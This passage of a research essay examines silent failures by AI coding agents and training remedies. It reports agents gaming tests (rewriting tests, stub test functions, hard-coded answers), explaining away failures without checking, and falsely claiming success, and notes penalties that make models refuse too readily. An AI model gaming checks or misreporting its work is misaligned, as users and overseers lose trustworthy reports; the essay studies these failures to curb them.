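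This can change whether reviewing is worthwhile. Suppose every failure that gets through takes up 100 minutes of the user's time later. For agent B, reviewing everything takes 2,250 minutes in total (1,350 for the reviews and 900 for the nine failures that still get through), compared with 3,000 without review. For agent A, the total is 1,800 minutes with review and 1,500 without. A user who wants to save time will therefore review agent B's work but stop reviewing agent A's. Agent A still takes less of the user's time, but all 15 of its silent failures get through, compared with nine of B's.

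The 15 minutes and the 70% catch rate are illustrative, and the model leaves out correct results that a reviewer wrongly rejects. The catch rate may also drop as agents change. If it fell by 18 points, about as much as it did for Wen and colleagues' student judges, each failure caught from agent B would take about 87 minutes, and the reviewer would miss 14 or 15.

### Looking for a shortcut

Users could save most of this time if they had a quick way to tell which results to review, and the agent's own testing might be one. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten coding agents 73 tasks in which a feature grows over two to ten stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and extends its earlier code. Hidden tests grade every stage, but the agent never learns the result, and nobody repairs a stage that failed.

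The agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing self-test. A user who reviewed only the 367 stages with a failing self-test would have found roughly 200 of the 1,304 failures.

The self-tests were weak partly because agents tested their own reading of the specification. Even when their tests covered every requirement, 45% of stages failed. To check whether the hidden tests were fair, one of the researchers examined 60 of these failures, excluding any that followed an earlier failed stage. In 34, a specification explicitly stated the correct behaviour, and in another 12 the specifications implied it.

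Some of these failures would have surfaced quickly. In 236 of the 1,304, the hidden tests didn't compile with the agent's code, often because a function was missing or took the wrong parameters. Anyone who tried to use that function would have seen an error.

The length of a run doesn't help much in finding silent failures either. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which also has agents build on their own code, compared sessions in which the same model attempted the same step. Passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long, with a median ratio of 1.05. In many of the failures, the log contained evidence of the defect, but the agent explained it away or stopped anyway.

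Wang, Wu and colleagues found the same habit. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. It had checked this in only 23 cases, by running the test on the stage's starting code. Some of these claims may have been true, but the user would have to check them.

A second model could review the work, but the evidence for that is not encouraging. Of the 170 silent security failures that Bai and colleagues confirmed, 115 came from systems that divide the work among copies of a model with different roles. In 87 of those, the flaw got past a copy acting as reviewer. In one task, the planner did not specify that user-supplied file paths must stay inside a safe folder. The engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer checked that the program worked and approved it.

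These numbers don't give a catch rate for model reviewers, because the 170 would not include any flaw that a reviewer caught and the system then fixed. The reviewers were also all GPT-4o-mini. Advani trained detectors on labelled examples to spot false successes. On familiar kinds of task, they scored about 0.90 on average for agents they had not seen, where guessing gives 0.5, but they scored only 0.66 to 0.70 on an unfamiliar kind of task.

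Comparing several agents' answers may not reveal silent failures either. On 26 tasks, at least three of Bai and colleagues' seven systems failed silently with the same type of weakness, and these cases made up 107 of the 170 silent failures. Every system used the same model, though, so this may be weak evidence about agents built on different models.

An automatic security scanner narrowed the search for Bai and colleagues. It flagged 252 patches, and a person confirmed 170 of them, or about 1.5 reviews per failure found. Reading all 1,030 patches would have taken about six reviews per failure. The saving applies only to the kinds of security flaw the scanner recognises, and the 170 exclude any it missed.

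### Damage until discovery

The harm from a silent failure depends on how much damage it does per day and how many days pass before someone finds it. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, measured the harm from such a delay. They had agents write programs that would play three video games, adjust the number of servers for a simulated online service, or compile daily reports in AppWorld's simulated apps, all without a model monitoring them. The agents revised the programs until they scored well. The researchers then changed something in the environment and counted a failure if a program's performance fell by more than half.

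For many of the programs, the instructions told the agent to include checks on whatever its rules relied on. The table shows how often these checks failed to raise an adequate alarm in programs written by OpenAI's Codex agent.

| Setting | Failures missed by the program's own checks |
|---|---|
| Seaquest (game) | 52% |
| Kangaroo (game) | 55% |
| Online service | 64% |
| AppWorld | 89% |
| Craftax (game) | 0 of 8 |

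In the game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. After a change made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one. Rescues fell to zero, but the program raised no alarm because its check had nothing to test.

Cao and colleagues found that Codex could usually fix the programs once they called it back, even when they didn't tell it what had changed. Of the failures that had raised no alarm, it repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in AppWorld.

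They then replayed ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before day 4, and varied only what triggered the agent's return. A value of 1 means the program achieved as much over the ten days as it would have if the environment had not changed.

| What called the agent back | Seaquest | Online service |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| A monitor built from records of normal runs | 0.81 | 0.83 |
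| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 |

When nothing called the repairer, the program worked well for three days and delivered very little afterwards. Replacing the program's own checks with the monitor added 0.35 in Seaquest and 0.28 in the online service. Keeping the program's checks but making every repair perfect added only 0.01 and 0.03, because the repairer can't help until something calls it.

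The monitor also raised many needless alarms because it reacted to harmless changes. In the online service, it called the agent in 83% of the deployments with a change, while the programs' own checks did so in 42%. The monitor was still the better choice unless a call cost more than 3.7 days of the program's work.

The miss rates are uncertain because five of the changes accounted for 187 of the 295 failures in Seaquest, and only the AppWorld data can rule out a true rate below one half. The result also depends on the instructions. When Cao and colleagues told Codex that it would be called back only for a broken check, the share of failures its new programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Three open models given the same explanation still missed 84% to 100%. Codex could evidently write good checks but didn't when versions of a program were kept only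 for their score. That selection resembles an outcome reward, although it changed the programs rather than the model's weights.

### Two days without a live show

*The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) shows how such delays arise in real use. Meiklejohn built Zabriskie, a small app for concertgoers, with AI agents. A background job looked once a minute for shows whose start time had passed and marked them as live, which triggered notifications and opened a chat.

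The feature launched on March 21 but did nothing because the server lacked time-zone data. The program got an empty value for every venue and skipped every show without logging an error. On March 26 it broke again and stayed broken for 48 hours. The job still ran every minute but found no shows. Meiklejohn had no monitoring or test that could have caught this, and the only sign was that nothing happened.

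Other errors lasted longer. He had asked Claude to add coordinates for every venue, and the job appeared to be done. During an outage on April 2, he found that 204 of 684 scheduled shows had no coordinates. The next day he found 288 duplicate shows. They had been accumulating for weeks because the code meant to prevent them required venue names to match exactly, so it missed duplicates whose names differed slightly, such as by a leading "The".

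This is a single developer's report on a hobby-sized project, and he classified its incidents himself. Of the 64 he had logged, 13 involved a hidden or suppressed failure. The harm was also mild, since users only missed notifications.

Large companies can also take time to find a silent bug, whoever wrote it. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic released a change to its Claude Code agent that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working but with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic fixed the bug 15 days after the release, on April 10, according to InfoQ (2026). Users can easily mistake this kind of forgetfulness for an ordinary lapse by the model, so a bug can go unnoticed even when many of them see its effects.

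Even a short delay in finding a failure can be expensive if losses build up fast. Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, priced a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12 after a faulty change to the code that supplies its prices. Traders and bots rushed to exploit the error, and Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* puts the resulting bad debt at $1.8 million. Claude Opus 4.6 had co-authored the change. The security auditor who first blamed the model later conceded that senior developers could have made the same mistake, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*.

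### When later work rests on the error

A silent failure also gets harder to trace as people and agents build on it. One FeatureArc task begins with a function that starts a run and returns its identifier. The second stage adds a function that starts a run and waits for it to finish. If the first function returned a wrong identifier, the fault might only show up when the second function waited forever, and a developer would probably start by looking in the second function.

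The agents passed the hidden tests of new behaviour in 70.2% of stages that followed a successful stage, but in only 22.6% of those that followed a failed one. Part of this gap could arise because a hard task is likely to cause failures at every stage. But when Wang, Wu and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, the pass rates were still 72.6% after a success and 29.0% after a failure. That comparison doesn't control for differences between the agents, since a weaker agent is more likely to fail both stages. However, inspection of the logs and code showed that defects from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of the failures in later ones.

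In 94.9% of stages after a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so here too finding the problem was harder than fixing it. Of the 525 task attempts with at least one failed stage, only 14 ended with the whole feature working. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 83.6% of first stages, but it completed only 49.3% of the features.

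An earlier error also makes the agent's own tests less informative. Among stages with passing self-tests, 28.7% were wrong when the previous stage had passed, compared with 75.5% when it had failed.

Repairs can make later failures harder to trace, as they did in Zabriskie. An early fix for the time-zone problem made the database return times as text. A later change required proper time values, and the mismatch caused the two-day failure. On April 2, another fix set a default start time of 7 p.m. for shows that had none. The next evening's concert was in the database twice, once with its real start time of 7:30 and once with no time, so the duplicate went live first and people who had signed up for the real show got no notification. Each fix was reasonable for the fault it addressed, but to explain the missing notifications, Meiklejohn had to connect the previous day's default with a duplicate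 that another AI tool had created.

The agent's reports may not help much with this kind of reconstruction. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, including failed attempts, workarounds and unresolved risks. Readers could recover 92.7% of the answers from the full record of the agent's work, 73.6% from the complete terminal output, and 52.0% from the agent's reports to the user. When the reports didn't provide an answer, it was most often because they mentioned the relevant point in too little detail. The agents could answer 93.6% of the questions, so a user who asks before the session ends can learn much more than one who investigates weeks later from saved reports.

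A false report can also lead the user to look for the fault in the wrong place. In a case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the findings. But the search screen still sent its own limit of 100 instead of using the default. A user who believed the report would rule out the limit as the cause of the missing findings and look elsewhere.

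Once someone finds a silent error, they may need to recheck other work that had seemed fine. Hawaii Public Radio's *UHERO fellow admits error in energy report came from AI* (2026) describes an economist who let an AI assistant summarise a study and didn't check the summary because it looked right. His report stated that contract prices for solar power with storage had been "flat to falling" between 2018 and 2024, but they had doubled. He then audited the whole report, found a few more mistakes and withdrew it. If the assistant had visibly failed to open the study, he would have lost a few minutes.

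### When a crash costs more

Visible failures can do more damage than silent ones. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) describes how an AI coding tool at Amazon deleted and recreated a cloud environment. Nobody had to search for this failure, but it still caused a 13-hour outage.

Suppose the online shop with the faulty delivery fee takes 20 orders an hour and earns 10 euros on each. If the error stops all orders and takes an hour to fix, the shop loses 200 euros. If the program charges nothing for delivery instead, the shop loses 6 euros per order, or 120 euros an hour. This silent failure costs less than the one-hour crash for the first 100 minutes, but after two unnoticed days it has cost 5,760 euros. But a crash that took a full day to fix would cost 4,800 euros, as much as 40 hours of free delivery.

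A service that must not stop, such as one that dispatches ambulances, may be much better off continuing with an approximate value than crashing. But it can still alert an operator when it does this.

Some crashes also begin as silent failures. Fortune (2026) quotes David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code-review tools, on an AI assistant's code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's systems. He said the code might have passed a quick review and would then have crashed the database. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) describes a mistake that reached a running system. While moving code between files, a model changed a `break` to a `continue`, which turned an error-logging step into an infinite loop and brought the system down. The mistake produced no error when the code went into use, and an error message at that point would have prevented the outage.

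## Training and checking that keep failures visible

The argument that outcome training favours silent failure needs all five of its premises, so in principle a developer only has to make one of them false. But the known remedies only weaken a premise, and some work on tricks but not on ordinary mistakes.

### Paying for admitted failure

The first premise holds when wrong work and an admission of failure both earn 0. A developer can instead give +1 for correct work, 0 for an admission and −c for wrong work. If p is the agent's chance of success, then:

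expected reward for submitting = p − (1 − p) × c

Submitting raises the expected score only if p is greater than c/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 75% for c = 3. Kalai and colleagues recommend penalties of this kind. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a growing number of researchers use them as training rewards.

The formula assumes that the check never makes a mistake. If it accepts every correct result but also a fraction f of wrong ones, then:

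expected reward for submitting = p + (1 − p) × [f − (1 − f) × c]

Suppose an agent earns 1 for an accepted result, loses c for a rejected one, and gets 0 for admitting failure. If c is 3, the agent has a 10% chance of success, and the check accepts 10% of wrong results, submitting is worth −2.24 on average, so the agent does better to admit failure. If the check accepts 90% of wrong results, as it might when the agent rewrites the tests, submitting is worth +0.64. The penalty therefore deters guessing but not a trick that usually gets past the check. Deterring this trick would take a c above about 10, and no penalty would deter a trick that always passes. With c that high, an agent with an honest patch would need to be about 91% sure it would be accepted before submitting it.

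Che and colleagues show that GRPO can also cancel the effect of making the penalty larger than the reward. Suppose seven of eight attempts admit failure and the eighth submits a patch. A wrong patch gets a reward of −3 and an advantage of −2.65, while a correct one gets a reward of +1 and an advantage of +2.65. The two advantages are equal in size because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Training therefore favours submitting whenever the patch is more than 50% likely to be correct, instead of the intended 75%. This happens when submissions are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one.

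Penalties can also make an agent give up too readily. *KARL* (2026) reports that models trained with c = 1 can start refusing early in training and never recover. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent this in search agents by rewarding a refusal less when the agent can usually answer the question. Excessive refusal is easy to miss because a model that stops answering raises its average reward by no longer losing points.

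Che and colleagues propose that the model should always answer and also state how likely it is to be right. The developer decides later which answers to use. Training scores the estimate as 1 minus its squared error, so a wrong answer scores 0.19 if the stated confidence was 90%, and 0.96 if it was 20%. A coding agent trained this way would have a reason to add the caveat, which has no effect on a plain outcome reward. But it would learn to estimate the chance that the check accepts its patch, which is close to 100% if it has gamed the tests.

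A developer can also reward a model for proof of failure. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked two small models whether short Python functions were correct. The answer "correct" always earned a fixed reward, because no test can prove that a program is correct. The answer "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input on which the function failed.

Before reinforcement learning, 73.5% of one model's proposed inputs worked. If the reward for answering "correct" is 1, the reward for a working input must exceed 1/0.735, or about 1.36, for the honest answer to a buggy function to get the higher average reward. No run above this threshold ended with the model calling nearly all buggy programs correct, although some came close early on and then recovered.

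Much larger rewards for "buggy" verdicts caused the opposite error, with models calling correct programs buggy. When the reward for "buggy" averaged three times the reward for "correct", the two models recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct programs. When it averaged twice as much, they recognised about as many as before training. The useful range was fairly narrow and depended on how good the model already was at finding bugs. The models also judged other people's short functions, and those judgements are easier to reward than an agent's judgement of its own work on a large project.

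### Repairing the check

The second premise is that the check accepts some wrong results. LEGO-RL, the training system that Du and colleagues built, guards against this in several ways. It withholds the grading tests until the agent has finished, then reverts any edits the agent made to test files. The agent gains nothing by weakening a test, and it can't write special cases for inputs it has never seen. The SWE-smith grader described earlier also restored the tests, but it left special-casing possible.

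Other defences stop the agent from copying a fix. LEGO-RL hides the repository's history while the agent works and restricts network access with a firewall that the agent can't change. Du and colleagues also removed tasks in which the grader itself applied the reference fix.

The researchers measured how often agents used these shortcuts before adding the defences but not after, so the defences' effect on cheating is unknown. They do not claim to have stopped every exploit. However, they sorted one agent's results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified at the first and last of 26 evaluations during training.

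| Outcome | First evaluation | Last evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 63.8% | 68.6% |
| Edited the right file without fixing the issue | 26.2% | 21.8% |
| Edited the wrong file | 6.4% | 3.0% |
| Used up its budget repeating itself | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| Made no edit | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Environment or grader failed | 0.4% | 0.4% |

If the wrong edits count as silent failures and the last three rows as visible ones, silent failures fell from 32.6% to 24.8% of tasks, while visible failures rose from 3.6% to 6.6%. The share of finished-looking patches that were wrong fell from about 34% to 27%. If visible failures had been turning into silent ones, silent failures would have risen and visible failures would have fallen.

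This comes close to the before-and-after count that the other training studies lack. However, Du and colleagues sorted the runs by what the agent did to the files, not by what it told the user, so the agent may have honestly warned the user about some of the wrong edits. They also ran this training only once and did not train a second agent without the defences, so the defences may not have caused the result.

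Tests can be wrong even when they are hidden from the agent. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks taken from real GitHub issues. Claude and GPT models judged whether each test of the new behaviour required something the agent couldn't have known. A suspected error counted only if the tests rejected an alternative fix that followed the issue. By this standard, the tests rejected correct fixes in 1,091 of 2,001 judged tasks, or 55%.

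In one pandas task, the issue called for a warning without giving its text, but the hidden test required the exact wording of the original fix. All eight attempts in one training group added a warning. Two reproduced the original sentence and passed, while four others failed only because their wording differed, so GRPO rewarded the agent for recalling a sentence.

The 55% figure depends on the models' judgement of which fixes were reasonable. When two of the researchers reviewed 45 flagged requirements without knowing the verdicts, both agreed in 33 cases that neither the issue nor the code settled what was required. The true rate may be somewhat lower, but such errors are clearly common.

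Removing or repairing the flawed tasks improved training. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on 512 audited tasks scored 2.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than the same model trained on 512 original tasks of similar difficulty. Dropping only the tasks that the model never solved did not produce this gain. Most of those tasks were flawed, but GRPO learns almost nothing from tasks with no successful attempts, so the harmful flaws were in tasks that the model sometimes solved.

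Wrong patches that pass matter more for silent failure, and the audit made much less progress on them. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches, 26.1% were wrong, and the models couldn't determine whether another 37.3% were. A patch counted as wrong only if a script showed that it broke something that worked in both the original code and the accepted fix. When the two researchers checked 15 of these patches by hand, one judged 10 wrong and the other 12.

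Zhang and colleagues turned such scripts into 493 new tests, which covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong patches. But training the model with these tests hardly reduced how often it wrote wrong patches. It passed the new tests only 0.4 points more often than the model trained without them in one pair of runs, and 1.8 points more often in another.

Scores on other benchmarks didn't change detectably either, but those benchmarks' tests also accept wrong patches, so they couldn't have shown much improvement. The new tests may also have covered too few tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that Arctic-SWE, a similar project, found a gain from stricter tests on 4,889 tasks, but with only one run per comparison. They don't settle how to keep the remaining wrong patches from passing.

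One of their results is also relevant to the fourth premise. In the runs without the new tests, those tests would have rejected about 19% of the passing patches on the 143 tasks, and this share stayed level throughout training. This matches the earlier result for short MBPP exercises and extends it to a larger model on real repositories.

Even good tests check only the final patch. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) finds that passing can remain linked to shortcuts after developers close the known leaks, and it proposes a monitor that covers the whole run and corrects the reward if the agent seems to have cheated. Penalising the gaming that a monitor detects can leave gaming that is harder to detect. Yang and colleagues see the same risk in training agents against an imperfect detector of false claims.

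### Limiting how the model changes

A developer can also leave a faulty check in place and limit what the model learns from it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems. The grader called a function named `run_tests` and accepted a version written by the model as long as it ran without an error. A function that tested nothing could therefore earn the same reward as a correct solution.

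They trained the model under one system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, and added a penalty for changes in how the model responded without that prompt, when it acts as its usual assistant persona. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the trained model's probabilities are from the original model's. The table gives the results under the training prompt.

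| Training | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions that used the trick |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| GRPO with a penalty for changes under the training prompt | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with the persona penalty | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The more common penalty in the third row also stopped the hacking, but correct solutions improved less than with the persona penalty. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so this difference is less certain than the drop in hacking.

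Zhao and colleagues suggest that the persona penalty makes the model less likely to try the trick, so training rarely has a successful attempt to reinforce. If so, the method weakens the third premise as well as the fourth. The 49.8% and 0.2% figures come from separate runs, both started from the original model. The method therefore prevented hacking, but there is no evidence yet that it can stop a model that already hacks.

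The penalty has also been tried in reinforcement learning on only one small model and one known flaw, and the hacking rate counts only exploits of that flaw. Because the penalty discourages responses that the original model would rarely give, it should do little about bad habits that model already has, such as catching exceptions too broadly because human programmers do so.

A second experiment concerns the fifth premise, that habits carry over from training to use. The same model learned to hack by imitating examples under one prompt. Without the penalty, it hacked about as often under other prompts (69.5%) as under the training prompt (69.0%). With the penalty, it hacked in 10.7% of cases under other prompts and 74.2% under the training prompt, so the penalty mostly confined the habit to the training prompt. That would help users whose requests don't resemble that prompt, but a developer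 can't count on this because a user's instructions might happen to resemble it.

### Rewarding honest reports

OpenAI's work on confessions, from December 2025, gives an agent a reason to describe its work honestly, which the other remedies do little to provide. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) recounts, OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer and rewarded the confession's honesty independently of the task. An agent that games a test keeps its reward for passing even if it confesses, so it has no incentive to hide the trick. The agent may still game tests, but anyone who reads the confession can see that it did.

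OpenAI reported that the confessions missed little of the misbehaviour. But a model can confess a failure only if it has some information about it. If an agent misreads the task and its own tests pass, it may have nothing to confess, even though its patch is wrong.

Confessions use the same weights as the main answers, so training for honesty could in theory make the model worse at its tasks. *Split Personality Training*, a later paper, puts the honest persona in a small set of additional weights, which developers switch off while the model does its main work and switch on for the report. Training those weights therefore can't make the model worse at the task, but it also can't make the model cheat less.

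Rewarding honest reports requires a good way to score them. If a grader only penalises false claims, the safest strategy for an agent is to report very little. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing a grader on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one hedged too heavily. They also suggest scoring the report separately from the task.

In one case, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had only imported the code that tooltips need. A faithful report would list six places as finished and one as unfinished. A vaguer report, such as "I worked on the tooltips", would contain no false claim, but it would hide the unfinished place just as well as the original.

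### Requiring evidence

Developers can also ask for honest reports without retraining the model. In the experiment with failed tools described earlier, Zhu and colleagues reduced false claims of success most with an "evidence contract", a fixed format with fields for the status of the task, the evidence for it, any limitation and the next action. The table shows how often each model claimed a success it had no evidence for when given this format, ordinary instructions, or a simple request not to claim anything it hadn't observed.

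| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to be transparent | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |

Asking for transparency worked well for Sonnet 5 but much less well for Nemotron and Ministral. The contract worked for every model without causing blanket refusals. Human annotators rated 98.8% of responses under the contract as useful, for example because they suggested a sensible next step, compared with 74.9% under the ordinary instructions.

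The experiment can't show whether the contract also leads models to deny real successes, because a tool failed in every task and a model that always reported failure would have made no false claims. The contract changed the wording, rules and format together, so it isn't clear which of them helped. The scorer could also often tell from an answer's format which instructions the model had received.

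The failures also produced explicit error messages that the model could see. An unopened file, like those in OverclaimBench, produces no such message. An evidence field might help there if the agent had to list the files it had opened, because a program could check the list against the log. Without that check, the agent could fill in the field as carelessly as it writes "all done".

### Checking the result without the agent

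A check of the actual result doesn't depend on the agent's report. For the online shop with the faulty delivery fee, a program could place a test order for product 7 and check whether the total is 46 euros. A second test could disconnect the database and check that the checkout page shows an error instead of offering free delivery. Using such checks as the training reward weakens the second premise, and users can run the same checks on finished work from any agent.

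The low rate of false claims in Advani's telecom tasks is only suggestive evidence that agents make fewer of them when the customer can check the result. An experiment that let some customers check but not others, on the same tasks, would be much more informative.

The check also has to run where the agent can't interfere with it, and on inputs the agent hasn't seen. The agent couldn't interfere with the strict grader that Hu and colleagues used, but it had seen the inputs, so the grader still accepted hard-coded answers.

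The harder part is deciding what the correct result is. That is easy for a delivery fee of 6 euros, but a vague bug report often leaves the correct result unclear, as the SWE-Gym audit found for many tasks.

Sometimes a rough check is enough. In Meiklejohn's concert app, comparing the number of shows scheduled each day with the number marked live would have exposed the two-day failure on the first day with a show.
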